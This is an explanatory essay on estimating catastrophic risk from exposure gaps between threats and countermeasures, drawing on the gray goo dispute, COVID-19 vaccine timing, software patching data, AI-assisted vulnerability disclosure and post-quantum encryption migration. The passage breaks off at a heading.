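# Judging catastrophic risk when every threat is assumed to have a countermeasure: exposure during development time and the case for halting

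## The question, and the nanotechnology dispute that posed it

Arguments about dangerous technologies often depend on whether anyone can defend against them. A vaccine may stop a new pathogen, a patch may fix a software flaw, and some kind of shield may block a weapon. But even if every threat has a countermeasure, whether anyone can counter it in time is a separate question. A vaccine that arrives a year into a pandemic does nothing for the people who have already died.

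Some assessments of catastrophic risk use that separation. The assessor grants that people can eventually counter every threat, then asks how much danger builds up before each defence is ready and in use. This way of reasoning has no agreed name and no founding text. It appears in disputes over nanotechnology, biology, computer security, AI and the economics of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). People who reason this way usually want to decide whether to stop a technology, slow it down or let it run.

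### The basic terms

A *countermeasure* is anything that prevents a threat, blocks it or limits its harm. Examples include vaccines, software patches and safer designs that remove a threat at its source. The *countermeasurability assumption* is the working premise that people can counter every threat in the assessment with enough effort, however long it takes.

The *exposure gap* is the time between a threat becoming usable and its countermeasure being widely in use. The gap continues after the countermeasure is invented, because a vaccine protects no one while it sits in a laboratory freezer. *Residual exposure* is the danger that remains under the countermeasurability assumption. It includes both the danger that accumulates during exposure gaps and whatever gets past the countermeasures afterwards.

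Putting a number on this takes two more terms. The *hazard* is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. The *cumulative hazard*, H, is the hazard added up over the period in question, and it gives a probability of catastrophe of

1 − e^(−H)

If a threat has a hazard of 0.01 a month and its countermeasure needs a year to come into wide use, the cumulative hazard over that year is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. The probability of catastrophe during the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. (It is slightly below 12 percent because the catastrophe can happen only once.) If the countermeasure takes six months instead, the probability drops to about 6 percent, solely because people spend less time undefended against the same threat.

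### Joy's case for giving the technology up

One of the clearest early disputes over this question concerned machines that nobody has built. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler described molecular assemblers, devices that would put products together molecule by molecule and could make copies of themselves. He also described how replicators loose in the wild could turn living matter into more replicators, a scenario nicknamed "gray goo". Some nanotechnology researchers doubt that assemblers are possible at all, so the dispute is no guide to any present danger. It is worth following because participants mostly assumed the machines could be built and argued about the defences.

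Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, started the dispute with *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in the magazine *Wired*. He argued that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, unlike earlier weapons, can replicate, so one can become many. Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas the new technologies would require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers "quite likely within the next 20 years", meaning by 2020.

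Drexler had proposed defending against gray goo with an active shield of nanomachines, something like an immune system for the biosphere. Joy rejected this for two reasons. One was that these technologies are too powerful for anyone to shield against "in the time frame of interest", which is a weaker claim than saying that no shield is possible. Joy quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke making a similar point about missile defence, that a total defence might be feasible in a century or so, but the same technology would produce weapons far worse than missiles.

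The other ground was that the shield would itself be dangerous, because it might attack the biosphere the way an immune system can attack the body. Joy extended the point to robotics and genetic engineering, arguing that the side effects of developing shields against these technologies would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves.

Joy concluded that the only realistic course was *relinquishment*, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Joy's model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, together with the 1972 and 1993 treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Joy admitted that checking compliance would be difficult, because the new fields are commercial and forbidden work would look much like permitted work. Checking would require inspection on an unprecedented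 scale and scientists willing to blow the whistle on colleagues.

The essay doesn't estimate how long a shield would take to build, or how soon after the first assembler somebody could build a dangerous replicator. Without both estimates, "the time frame of interest" is undefined, and a reader can't check whether the shield would be ready in time.

### How much warning a replicator would give

Within weeks, Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, supplied some of the missing numbers. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) worked out how quickly replicators could consume the living world ("ecophagy" means eating the environment) and how early anyone would notice.

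Freitas estimated that the simplest workable replicator would contain about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in roughly 100 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria. If nothing else limited growth, the total mass would grow as e^(t/τ), where τ is the replication time. The carbon in all living things would support 1.2 × 10^15 kilograms of machinery, about 7 × 10^32 times the mass of one device. The natural logarithm of that factor is about 76, so reaching that mass would take about 76 replication times, or a little over two hours. A swarm that started from one place and drifted on the wind would need about a month to cover the globe, but an attacker who seeded a million sites would cut that to 40 minutes.

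Heat is a much firmer limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicator would release about 100 megajoules, so a swarm growing at full speed would boil or burn its food and show up on infrared sensors. A swarm that grew slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to finish. Freitas put that much warming near the threshold for immediate detection in the climate record. In a hotter scenario, with the average surface temperature held to 27°C, heat starts to limit growth once the swarm reaches 0.001 percent of the mass of living things, and the last 17 or so doublings then take about seven months.

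The case with the least warning is what Freitas called "gray dust," airborne replicators that run on sunlight and take their carbon from the air. The smallest durable version would copy itself in about 46 minutes. Starting from a single device, the dust would take nearly two days to reach 1 percent of the amount that blots out the sun, roughly the level at which existing instruments would detect it. It would reach 100 percent only about 3.5 hours later, because growing a hundredfold takes 4.6 replication times.

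Better detectors would add only hours of warning. Freitas suggested that improved dust monitors might detect the swarm at a hundred-millionth of its full mass, a million times smaller than at the 1 percent mark. By the same formula, this would lengthen the warning from 3.5 hours to about 14, a gain of less than two hours for each tenfold increase in sensitivity.

Freitas also designed a defence against the dust. Robots that do not replicate would carry a fine net up from a million launch sites, with 88 kilograms of robots at each, and sweep the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours. On these figures, the sky would go dark before the first sweep finished. Freitas replied that the dust stops growing exponentially once it blocks its own sunlight and would need another 72 days to use up the remaining carbon, so the defenders could catch up. But this only works if the robots are already at the million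 sites.

Freitas calculated how long defenders would have to respond if they already had a finished defence. The exposure gap is a separate period, the time it takes to develop that defence and put it in place. The response times, whether 3.5 hours or seven months, are too short to design and build a planet-wide defence, so the defence has to exist before the first hostile replicator does. The world is exposed during every month in which somebody could build the replicator and nobody has fielded the defence.

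Freitas stressed the need to prepare. Against a deliberate attack, in which replicators first multiply quietly and then switch to destroying things, defenders start with three advantages. They can stockpile machines in advance, their machines need not replicate during the fight, and wrecking a complex device is easier than building one. Once the destruction starts, only the stockpile keeps its full value. Freitas therefore recommended an immediate international moratorium on free-foraging artificial replicators, continuous infrared monitoring by satellite and a long research programme on countermeasures.

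### Whether the shield would come too late

In a mailing-list post that May, *Freitas on Gray Goo*, the programmer and cryptographer Hal Finney (2000) welcomed the paper's numbers but attacked its conclusion. The 20-month figure describes a swarm that eats the entire biosphere without anyone noticing, which Finney thought absurd. The seven-month figure depends heavily on the assumed waste heat of 100 megajoules per kilogram. Green plants already produce less than that (38, by Freitas's own figure), and at 10 megajoules per kilogram, seven months becomes about three weeks.

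Finney's more important objection concerned whether the threat or the defense would come first. To protect living cells against a deliberate attack, Freitas had imagined some 10^21 tiny machines that would inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney considered this among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable. Yet Freitas had expected high waste heat, and therefore a long warning, partly because he assumed the attackers' machines would be early and crude. If an attack needs only crude machines while the defense needs mature ones, the threat will come first, possibly by many years.

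This is the best support anyone in the dispute gave for Joy's claim about timing, and it assumes that the shield is possible. It doesn't settle the matter, because Freitas had also argued that a replicator able to digest every kind of living matter would take a long and deliberate effort to build, and the net against gray dust is much simpler than a patrol of every cell. The gap between the arrival of the threat and that of the defence depends on which threat and which defence one considers, and nobody estimated it.

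### Freitas's two premises and the targeted ban

Freitas took up relinquishment directly a few years later, in a book with the computer scientist Ralph Merkle and then alone. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, and Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, make the same argument in almost the same words. Attempts to block the research would make the world more dangerous, and this conclusion rests on two premises:

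1. Attempts to block the research will fail.
2. Such attempts will mostly block or slow responsible groups that are developing defences.

Freitas added to these the 2000 finding that countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. Together, these points imply that a ban would lengthen the exposure gap. The defence needs years of work, and the people who would do that work are the ones who obey the ban, while those who ignore it keep working on the weapons.

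Freitas conceded that a completely effective ban might avoid the danger in theory, but did not think it feasible to stop every group forever. For historical evidence, the essay relies on the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who observed that Britain barred private experiments with explosives and rocketry in 1875 and that German missiles later fell on London. This is thin evidence, because nearly seventy years separate the act from the missiles and much else happened in between. The historical record of bans varies from case to case.

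The premise about defenders depends on the ban's scope, since a ban on all nanotechnology would stop defensive research but a narrower one might not. Freitas proposed a *targeted ban*, which prohibits the most dangerous form of a technology and allows the rest, including defensive work. For nanotechnology, that form is a replicator that can survive and feed in the open. Manufacturing doesn't need such replicators. A factory machine can get its instructions from an external source instead of carrying them, and it can depend on a supplied ingredient not found in nature. Either restriction makes it very hard for the machine to multiply outside the factory. Freitas pointed out that the law already grades drugs, chemicals and explosives by danger.

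The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, had reached much the same position in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment of free-living replicators but argued that abandoning whole fields would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people. He took some comfort from computer viruses, where defences had kept the damage below a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit from computers. The comparison is weaker than it looks because antivirus defences improved by learning from repeated outbreaks, which society could withstand. Kurzweil replied in advance that people would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat. They might, but that response would come too late if the first outbreak were the catastrophe.

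If bans on research fail, the targeted ban might fail too. Freitas admitted that criminals and rogue states would break it, and answered that monitoring and defences already in position would deal with them. The ban therefore relies on the same countermeasures whose absence made the replicators so dangerous. It is still easier to maintain than a general ban, because few people would want to break it. Freitas quotes the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an advocacy group, as saying that gray goo has essentially no military or commercial value.

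In a reply of late 2000 that Freitas quotes, Joy called the shield "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it". Freitas mentions this objection in a parenthesis and moves on, but it deserved more attention because it is compatible with everything he had shown. A countermeasure can work and still create a new hazard, so an assessor who counts only the threats it removes will understate the danger.

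Joy's position shifted, but only partly. Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy today* reports a December 2003 interview in which Joy said that the technologies would not stop themselves and that people should "give the good guys a head start". This is close to what Freitas wanted, which was to speed up responsible groups and hinder the others. But when Huang (2006) interviewed Joy for *New Scientist* in *How much do we need to know?*, Joy still argued for limiting access to information and technologies that could give malign individuals unprecedented power.

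### Hughes's case for regulation

James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, agreed with Joy about the threats and with Freitas about bans. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) argued that governments could not and would not implement a moratorium, and that any comprehensive ban would stop signatories from preparing against countries that hadn't signed. He wanted international regulation instead, with agencies able to inspect laboratories, watch for the heat of rogue replicators and enforce the rules, using military force as a last resort.

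Hughes's argument about funding bears most on exposure gaps. Private firms have little reason to develop a defence against a disaster that hasn't happened, because there are no buyers yet. Hughes cited Project BioShield, the 2004 American programme that offered drug companies billions of dollars for vaccines and treatments against biological weapons and still struggled to attract them. If that is typical, defences advance more slowly than threats, because commerce funds the technology behind the threats while defences have to wait for public money. Hughes therefore argued for public funding, a tax on the firms that profit, and regulation in place before the threats emerge.

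Hughes's objection to bans also applies to much of this. The same chapter describes how the United States and other governments refused intrusive inspection under earlier arms treaties, and notes that dangerous work in biology or nanotechnology can be done in very small facilities. A regulator would face both problems, just as the enforcer of a ban would. Hughes conceded that calls for powerful world agencies may sound as quixotic as calls for abolition. But governments have less reason to resist regulation, because it leaves the benefits and the defensive research in place.

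### What a favourable assumption can show

An assessor might grant that every threat has a countermeasure, even though this may well be false, because the assumption favours the technology. It rules out the worst possibility, a threat that stays open for good, and leaves only the danger while the countermeasure is being developed. Dropping the assumption could only raise the exposure, so a large exposure found under it is strong evidence of danger and can't be attributed to pessimism about what engineers can achieve. In the example above, a year's wait for the countermeasure gave an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. If the countermeasure never came, the same hazard would give a 70 percent chance after ten years.

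A small exposure shows far less. The technology might be fairly safe, or the assumption might have removed exactly the threats that mattered, and there is no way to know which until somebody tests the assumption.

However, the assumption is generous only about whether countermeasures will arrive. An assessor who grants that they all will can still overestimate the risk by being far too pessimistic about the monthly hazard or about how long the countermeasures take. In the gray goo dispute, Freitas supplied response times and Finney gave a reason to expect the shield to arrive late, but no one estimated the hazard or the length of the gap, so no one could say how large the residual exposure was.

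Even a large, well-supported figure would not by itself justify a *halt* or a *delay*. A halt stops a line of development with no fixed date for resuming. A delay postpones development or release for a set time or until a stated condition is met. A case for halting needs four things.

- The exposure is large. Joy asserted this, and Finney gave the best reason to take it seriously.
- A delay would shrink the exposure. Freitas denied this for broad bans, on the ground that the defenders would lose the time and the attackers would not.
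- The reduction is worth its cost. Freitas counted the medical, environmental and economic benefits that a ban would forgo. Hughes added natural dangers, such as new diseases and asteroid impacts, that the same technologies might help people survive.
- The halt would hold. Joy thought verification difficult but achievable, while Freitas, Kurzweil and Hughes all expected broad bans to fail.

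## Estimating how long countermeasures take

Nobody in the gray goo dispute could estimate the exposure gap, because nobody had built either the replicators or the shield. But people have developed vaccines, patched software and replaced encryption many times, and they recorded the dates. An assessor can use those dates to estimate how long the countermeasure to a new threat would take, but can easily choose the wrong start or end date and get an estimate that is much too short.

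### The stages of development time

A countermeasure protects a population only after six things have happened:

1. Somebody notices the threat.
2. Somebody designs a response.
3. Testers check that it works and does no serious harm.
4. Manufacturers produce enough of it.
5. Distributors get it to the places that need it.
6. Enough people take it, or enough machines run it.

How long each stage takes depends on the field. Once a software patch is written, copying it takes almost no time, whereas manufacturing a vaccine can take months. Stages can also overlap, which makes the total time shorter than their sum. In 2020, manufacturers made COVID-19 vaccine before the trials had finished, at the risk of having to throw it away.

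Invention comes early in the list, so an estimate that stops there will be too short. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives an example from nuclear weapons. In the 1960s the United States began to fit its weapons with locks that open only with a code, to prevent unauthorised use. The locks worked and the government had made them mandatory, but the military resented them and took many years to put them into practice. Some units may have set the codes to a row of zeros. An estimate that treated the danger as over when the locks were invented, or when the government ordered them installed, would have been wrong by years.

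How many people or machines a countermeasure must reach to be effective depends on the threat. Vaccinated people are less likely to infect others, so a vaccine can stop an outbreak before everyone is vaccinated. A company may have to patch every machine on its network, because one unpatched machine may be enough to let an intruder in. A new encryption system protects messages only when both the sender and the recipient have it.

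The starting point matters as much as the speed. Suppose a threat becomes usable on date T, defenders notice it on date N, and the other five stages take a time D. Then

exposure gap = N + D − T

If defenders need four years and start on the day the threat becomes usable, the gap is four years. If they start six months late, it is four and a half years. If they start five years ahead, they finish a year early and there is no gap. Whether a countermeasure arrives in time therefore depends on when work starts as well as how long it takes. Vaccine makers usually start after the disease has appeared, while cryptographers have tried to start decades before anyone can break their codes. In software, defenders can start before or after attackers, depending on who finds the flaw first.

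### Vaccines and the 100-day goal

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best-documented case of a countermeasure developed in a hurry. Scientists released the genome of the virus on 10 January 2020, and the first person to get a vaccine outside a clinical trial received it about eleven months later, on 8 December (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022, *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*). The eleven months exclude the time it took to notice the virus, which was already spreading in Wuhan in December 2019, and the rollout after the first dose.

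In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) proposed cutting vaccine development time to 100 days for the next pandemic, and the G7 and G20 governments backed the goal. For COVID-19, CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* counts from the release of the genome, so meeting the goal would have meant first vaccinations in April 2020.

Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, estimated how much difference earlier vaccination would have made. They fitted a standard model of how an infection spreads through a population to the excess deaths in each of 180 countries and territories, excluding China. They then reran the pandemic in the model with vaccination starting 232 days earlier everywhere, which moved the start to 20 April 2020 for the earliest countries. They kept each country's actual pace of vaccination and actual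 lockdowns.

In the model, the earlier start prevented 8.33 million deaths by the end of 2021 (95 percent credible interval 7.70 to 8.68 million), or 57 percent of all excess deaths in the period. More than 6 million people would still have died with a vaccine available in 100 days.

Some of them would have died in the first 100 days. Many of the others would have died later, while waiting for a vaccine that existed. Barnsley and colleagues estimated how many by adding two improvements to the earlier start: manufacturers never ran out of stock, and every country vaccinated at least 40 percent of its people in the first year and gave boosters to 40 percent in the second. These raised the number of deaths prevented to 11.01 million. The extra 2.7 million lives depended entirely on production, distribution and uptake, so developing the vaccine faster would not have saved them.

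The benefit also varied widely by country income. Lower-middle-income countries accounted for 4.80 million of the 8.33 million deaths prevented, and high-income countries for only 1.33 million. Rich countries had less to gain because their actual vaccination campaigns had already prevented about 8 million deaths. Elsewhere, the vaccine often arrived after the delta variant, which killed many people in 2021. More than 40 countries missed the 20 percent coverage target set by COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme, and more than 90 missed the World Health Organization's target of 40 percent by the end of 2021.

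The exposure gap for COVID-19 closed at different times in different countries. It largely closed in Britain and Israel during 2021, but in dozens of countries it was still open at the end of that year, more than twelve months after the first dose.

The estimate of 8.33 million is probably too high, because it assumes that governments would have kept their restrictions in place despite having a vaccine. When Barnsley and colleagues assumed instead that countries would lift restrictions over two months once they had vaccinated their target groups, the figure fell to 5.76 million. Countries would have used part of the extra protection to reopen schools and shops, which is a benefit but means that closing a gap earlier doesn't reduce deaths proportionally. Variants that escape the vaccine might also have evolved sooner.

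More basically, the model assumes a 100-day vaccine. It estimates the benefit that vaccine would have had, so it is not evidence that anyone can make one that fast.

### How long software stays open to attack

Software gives far more data, because organisations install millions of patches every week and security companies record many of them. These records cover the later stages well but the first stage poorly.

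An attacker who finds a flaw has good reason to keep it secret, so it is hard to know how long attackers exploit flaws before anyone else discovers them. A flaw's age is the upper limit on that time. In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years and another that had been in FreeBSD for 17, according to TechRadar's *Patch window is officially dead as AI finds bugs faster than humans*. Attackers may never have found either flaw, but if they did, the exposure could have lasted decades, even though experts had examined the code many times.

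*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises the break-ins that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, gives another partial answer. Intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days overall and 122 days in espionage cases. One kind of hidden access lasted nearly 400 days. These figures don't measure how long the flaws themselves went unnoticed. But when defenders learn about a flaw only because somebody used it against them, they can't start on a patch until they notice the break-in.

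Once the flaw is known, attackers try to exploit it before people install the patch. According to Google's figures in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the average time from the release of a patch to the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025. A negative number means that, on average, attacks began before the patch came out.

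Defenders did not get much faster over the same period, and lately they have slowed down. The telecoms company Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as known to be exploited by attackers. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*, organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch such a flaw in 2025, up from 32 the year before. They fully patched only 26 percent of the listed flaws, down from 38 percent.

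In 2018, an organisation that took 43 days to patch a flaw would have finished 20 days before the average attack started. In 2025, the same organisation would have been exposed for about 50 days, because attacks now start nine or ten weeks earlier and its patching time is unchanged. This is only a rough illustration, since the two sources cover different sets of flaws.

#### Why the published times disagree

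Other published figures look quite different. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, examined 495 flaws that the security company VulnCheck first recorded as exploited in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025, and about 23 percent of the flaws were exploited on or before the day of publication. In the *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* from the security company Rapid7, the median time to appear on CISA's list is much shorter, at 5 days, and the mean is 28.5 days.

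Most of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of flaws. Rapid7 concentrates on severe, newly disclosed flaws, which can't have gone four years before their first attack, while Garrity included old ones. In VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), 148 of the 495 flaws (30 percent) had their first known attack more than a year after publication, including 55 after more than four years. Attackers keep going back to old flaws because enough machines still have them.

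All of these figures also leave out flaws that nobody attacks, which are the great majority. Garrity counted only 1.4 newly exploited flaws for every 100 newly published ones in the first half of 2026. The figure of minus 7 days, which means that attackers reach a flaw a week before its patch, helps estimate how quickly defenders must act when an attack does come, but applying it to every flaw would be far too pessimistic.

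#### The machines that nobody patches

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives the clearest picture of the last stage. Abbasi works for Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records, each covering one instance of a flaw on a particular machine. Qualys tracked the share of instances still open each week after CISA listed the flaw. In 2025, 35 percent were still open after 28 days, up from 27 percent in 2024. About 9 percent, or 47 million instances, had no prospect of being closed soon.

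Yet the median time from detecting an instance to closing it was only 9 days, the same as before. Both results can be right because the median includes only closed instances and leaves out the 47 million that stayed open, however long they last.

Abbasi attributes the decline in 2025 to volume. Organisations closed more instances than in any earlier year, but the number linked to CISA's list had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Qualys sells automated patching and recommends more automation, but whatever the merits of its product, the time a countermeasure takes depends on how many others are competing for the same people. Times recorded in a quiet period can therefore be a poor guide to a busy one.

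#### What happens when AI finds the flaws

AI has recently made the noticing stage much faster, which tests whether the other stages keep up. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source projects access to Mythos Preview before its general release so they could find and fix flaws first. Anthropic also scanned open-source software itself and reported what it found to the people who maintain each project.

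*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* counts the flaws the company has disclosed and those it knows have been patched. On 22 May, it listed 1,596 disclosed flaws, 97 of them patched (quoted in Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November, it listed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, with 629 patched (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number of flaws without a known patch tripled from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Some of those had been reported only weeks earlier and would have been unpatched at any realistic patching speed.

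The delay is now in the work that people still do by hand. By October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had manually reviewed only about 6,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Maintainers are short of time too, and some had already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. The same article gives an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw, but maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 reported by then. If that average covers only finished patches, it has the same weakness as Qualys's nine-day figure.

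Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) compares 37,966 findings with the 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and calls the result a staggering failure. The comparison is unfair because Anthropic had disclosed only about 5,100 of the findings, and maintainers can't fix flaws nobody has told them about. The ledger also lists fewer fixes than the 629 Anthropic knows of. And as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, it leaves out the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products.

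Garrity's claim about the burden on maintainers is better supported. The team behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports, rejecting 19 and confirming six as low severity. Reading all 25 took time the team could otherwise have spent on patches.

So far the backlog has not led to a wave of attacks. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers found with the help of AI, Garrity could confirm attacks on 14, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for other flaws. This is mildly reassuring, but if 30 percent of newly exploited flaws are more than a year old, a few months without a wave of attacks is weak evidence that none will come.

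Users still have to install the 629 patches. The industry convention is for finders to publish the details of a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Anthropic follows this convention and explains that the wait gives users time to update. Verizon's median of 43 days would use up nearly all of the 45-day wait, and half of the cases take longer. CISA now recommends patching the most dangerous flaws within three days.

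### Encryption and Mosca's inequality

Encryption is the case where defenders had the most warning. Mathematicians have known since the 1990s that a large enough quantum computer would break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic. Nobody has built one that large, and the US standards agency NIST has already published standards for a replacement, *post-quantum* encryption, which relies on different mathematics. Design and much of the testing are done, so most of the remaining time will go to migration, which means finding and replacing the old encryption in every system that uses it.

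Being early might seem to remove the problem. It doesn't, because an attacker can record encrypted data today and decrypt it years later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the consequence as a simple inequality. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years needed to migrate, and z the number of years until somebody can break the old code. Data is exposed if

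x + y > z

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 10 years (x), needs 8 years to migrate (y), and expects its current encryption to last another 15 (z). It would finish migrating seven years before the break, but some records would still be exposed because 10 + 8 is more than 15. A record encrypted in year 6 must stay secret until year 16, but an attacker who copied it could read it in year 15. The same is true of everything the hospital encrypts between year 5 and year 8, which is x + y − z, or three years' worth of data.

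This is another form of the earlier formula for the exposure gap. If defenders start today, N is zero and D is the migration time y. The threat becomes usable when an attacker can profit from recording the data, which is x years before the break, so T is z − x. The gap is then y − (z − x), or x + y − z.

The long secrecy period makes some losses impossible to prevent. If the data must stay secret for 10 years and the code will be broken in 7, anything an attacker copied in the last 3 years is already lost, even if the hospital migrates tonight. The US National Security Agency says attackers are collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, according to the Czech news report *Našli jsme slabiny v šifrování, které chrání internet* (Lupa.cz). Digital signatures are less affected because a forger gains little from copying them now, so for most signatures the question is whether y is greater than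 z.

Migration has been slow in the past. NIST reported in December 2025 that the move from the Triple DES encryption standard to its successor, AES, took 23 years. NIST has also warned that the move to post-quantum encryption will be much larger. Qryptonic (2025), which sells post-quantum services, repeated both the figure and the warning in a press release.

Rushing the testing stage is also dangerous. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July 2026 researchers used Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected, but if organisations had already migrated to HAWK, they would have had to start again, and the years spent on the first migration would have gained them little.

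#### The statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption and related methods that protect the internet. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. Their own migration had been "several years out", but they now plan to finish it in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier.

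In Mosca's terms, the companies cut y sharply. Outsiders can't calculate the benefit, because the companies did not name the algorithms or give a date by which somebody might break them. But the inequality can still show what kind of data benefits. Assume, for illustration, that "several years" meant four, that the new plan takes half a year, and that an attacker will be able to break the old code five years from now.

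| Data must stay secret for | Exposed under the old plan | Exposed under the new plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 2 years' worth | none |
| 10 years | 9 years' worth | 5.5 years' worth |
| 25 years | 24 years' worth | 20.5 years' worth |

The faster migration removes the exposure completely for short-lived secrets and protects three and a half years' worth of data for long-lived ones. Most of the data still exposed dates from before the announcement, assuming that the old system was in use for all of those years and that somebody copied the data. If z were 30 years, even the 25-year secrets would be safe under either plan.

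The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that the companies see no immediate threat, while the NSA calls the discoveries a "significant threat". They can both be right, because a break that is years away can still be urgent if the data must stay secret for a long time and moving to new encryption is slow.

OpenAI and Anthropic argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Finding them early does move N earlier, and the companies are withholding their methods to try to keep T from moving earlier too. However, both companies found weaknesses within the same few months, which suggests that a third group could do so, and the companies noted that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

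The new date also covers only two companies, both of which have skilled engineers, money and inside knowledge of the danger. Slower organisations, such as a small hospital, have none of these. A message between a migrated company and a customer who still has old software may get no benefit, so the value of y that matters for the internet as a whole is much closer to the value for slow organisations.

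### Errors that distort the estimate

The most serious error is to study only the threats that people eventually countered. Researchers identified HIV in 1983, and more than forty years later there is still no vaccine. A list of the years from each virus's discovery to its vaccine therefore has no entry for HIV, and any average calculated from that list leaves it out.

Leaving out threats that have no countermeasure yet can make development times look much shorter than they are. Suppose defenders have countered six of ten threats, after 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12 years, while the other four are still open after 20, 25, 30 and 40 years. The median for the six countered threats is 4 years. For all ten it lies between 8 and 12 years, because the four open threats have already lasted longer than 12 years. The mean for all ten can't be calculated yet, but it is at least 14.6 years, compared with 5.2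 for the six countered threats.

The countermeasurability assumption makes it more tempting to make this mistake and collect data only on threats that people have already countered. The assumption implies that an HIV vaccine will arrive, but it gives no reason to think that the vaccine will arrive quickly, so HIV should be entered as "more than 43 years". Statisticians have standard methods for using such unfinished records, and Qualys's tracking of open instances is one example.

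HIV also shows why the assessor must decide what counts as a countermeasure before collecting the data. Since the mid-1990s, combinations of drugs have kept people with HIV alive and later made them far less likely to pass it on. By the broad definition, which includes anything that limits the harm, the world has had a countermeasure for decades, though patients in poor countries waited years longer for the drugs than patients in rich ones. The gap is more than 43 years if only vaccines count, and much shorter if drugs count too. Either choice can be reasonable, as long as the assessor doesn't switch between them to suit the argument.

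A second error is to treat the fastest case as typical. The COVID-19 vaccine is the usual example, and Barnsley and colleagues describe its speed as unprecedented. Scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses and already knew which part of the virus to target, governments paid for production before the results were in, and the disease was so common that the trials could collect enough cases within months. A rarer or less familiar pathogen might offer none of these advantages. In software, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in a single version of Firefox. But Mozilla has paid engineers and a browser that normally updates itself, while many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers and on users who may never install the new version.

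Estimates can also be too long. For most of those 23 years, no working attack forced organisations off Triple DES, so many had little reason to hurry. In December 2026, two companies with a strong reason to hurry cut years off their plans. They haven't carried out the new plans yet, but it would still be wrong to assume that countermeasures always take 23 years. A better estimate starts from cases with similar urgency, technical difficulty and number of people to reach, and uses the whole spread of times those cases took.

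The last error is to ignore the people and machines that a countermeasure never reaches. If 9 percent of instances stay open indefinitely, coverage stops at 91 percent. The gap then closes eventually if wide use is defined as 90 percent coverage, but never if it is defined as 95 percent. The threshold should therefore depend on how many unprotected people or systems it would take to cause a catastrophe. Those still unprotected after the gap closes count towards the residual exposure, so turning these times into a probability requires the share still exposed at each date as well as the date on which the gap closes.

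## Calculating the residual exposure

An assessor needs a hazard rate to turn the length of a gap into a probability of catastrophe. Hazard rates are much harder to find than dates, and the arithmetic is simple by comparison. In the worked examples, figures without a named source are illustrative.

### One threat

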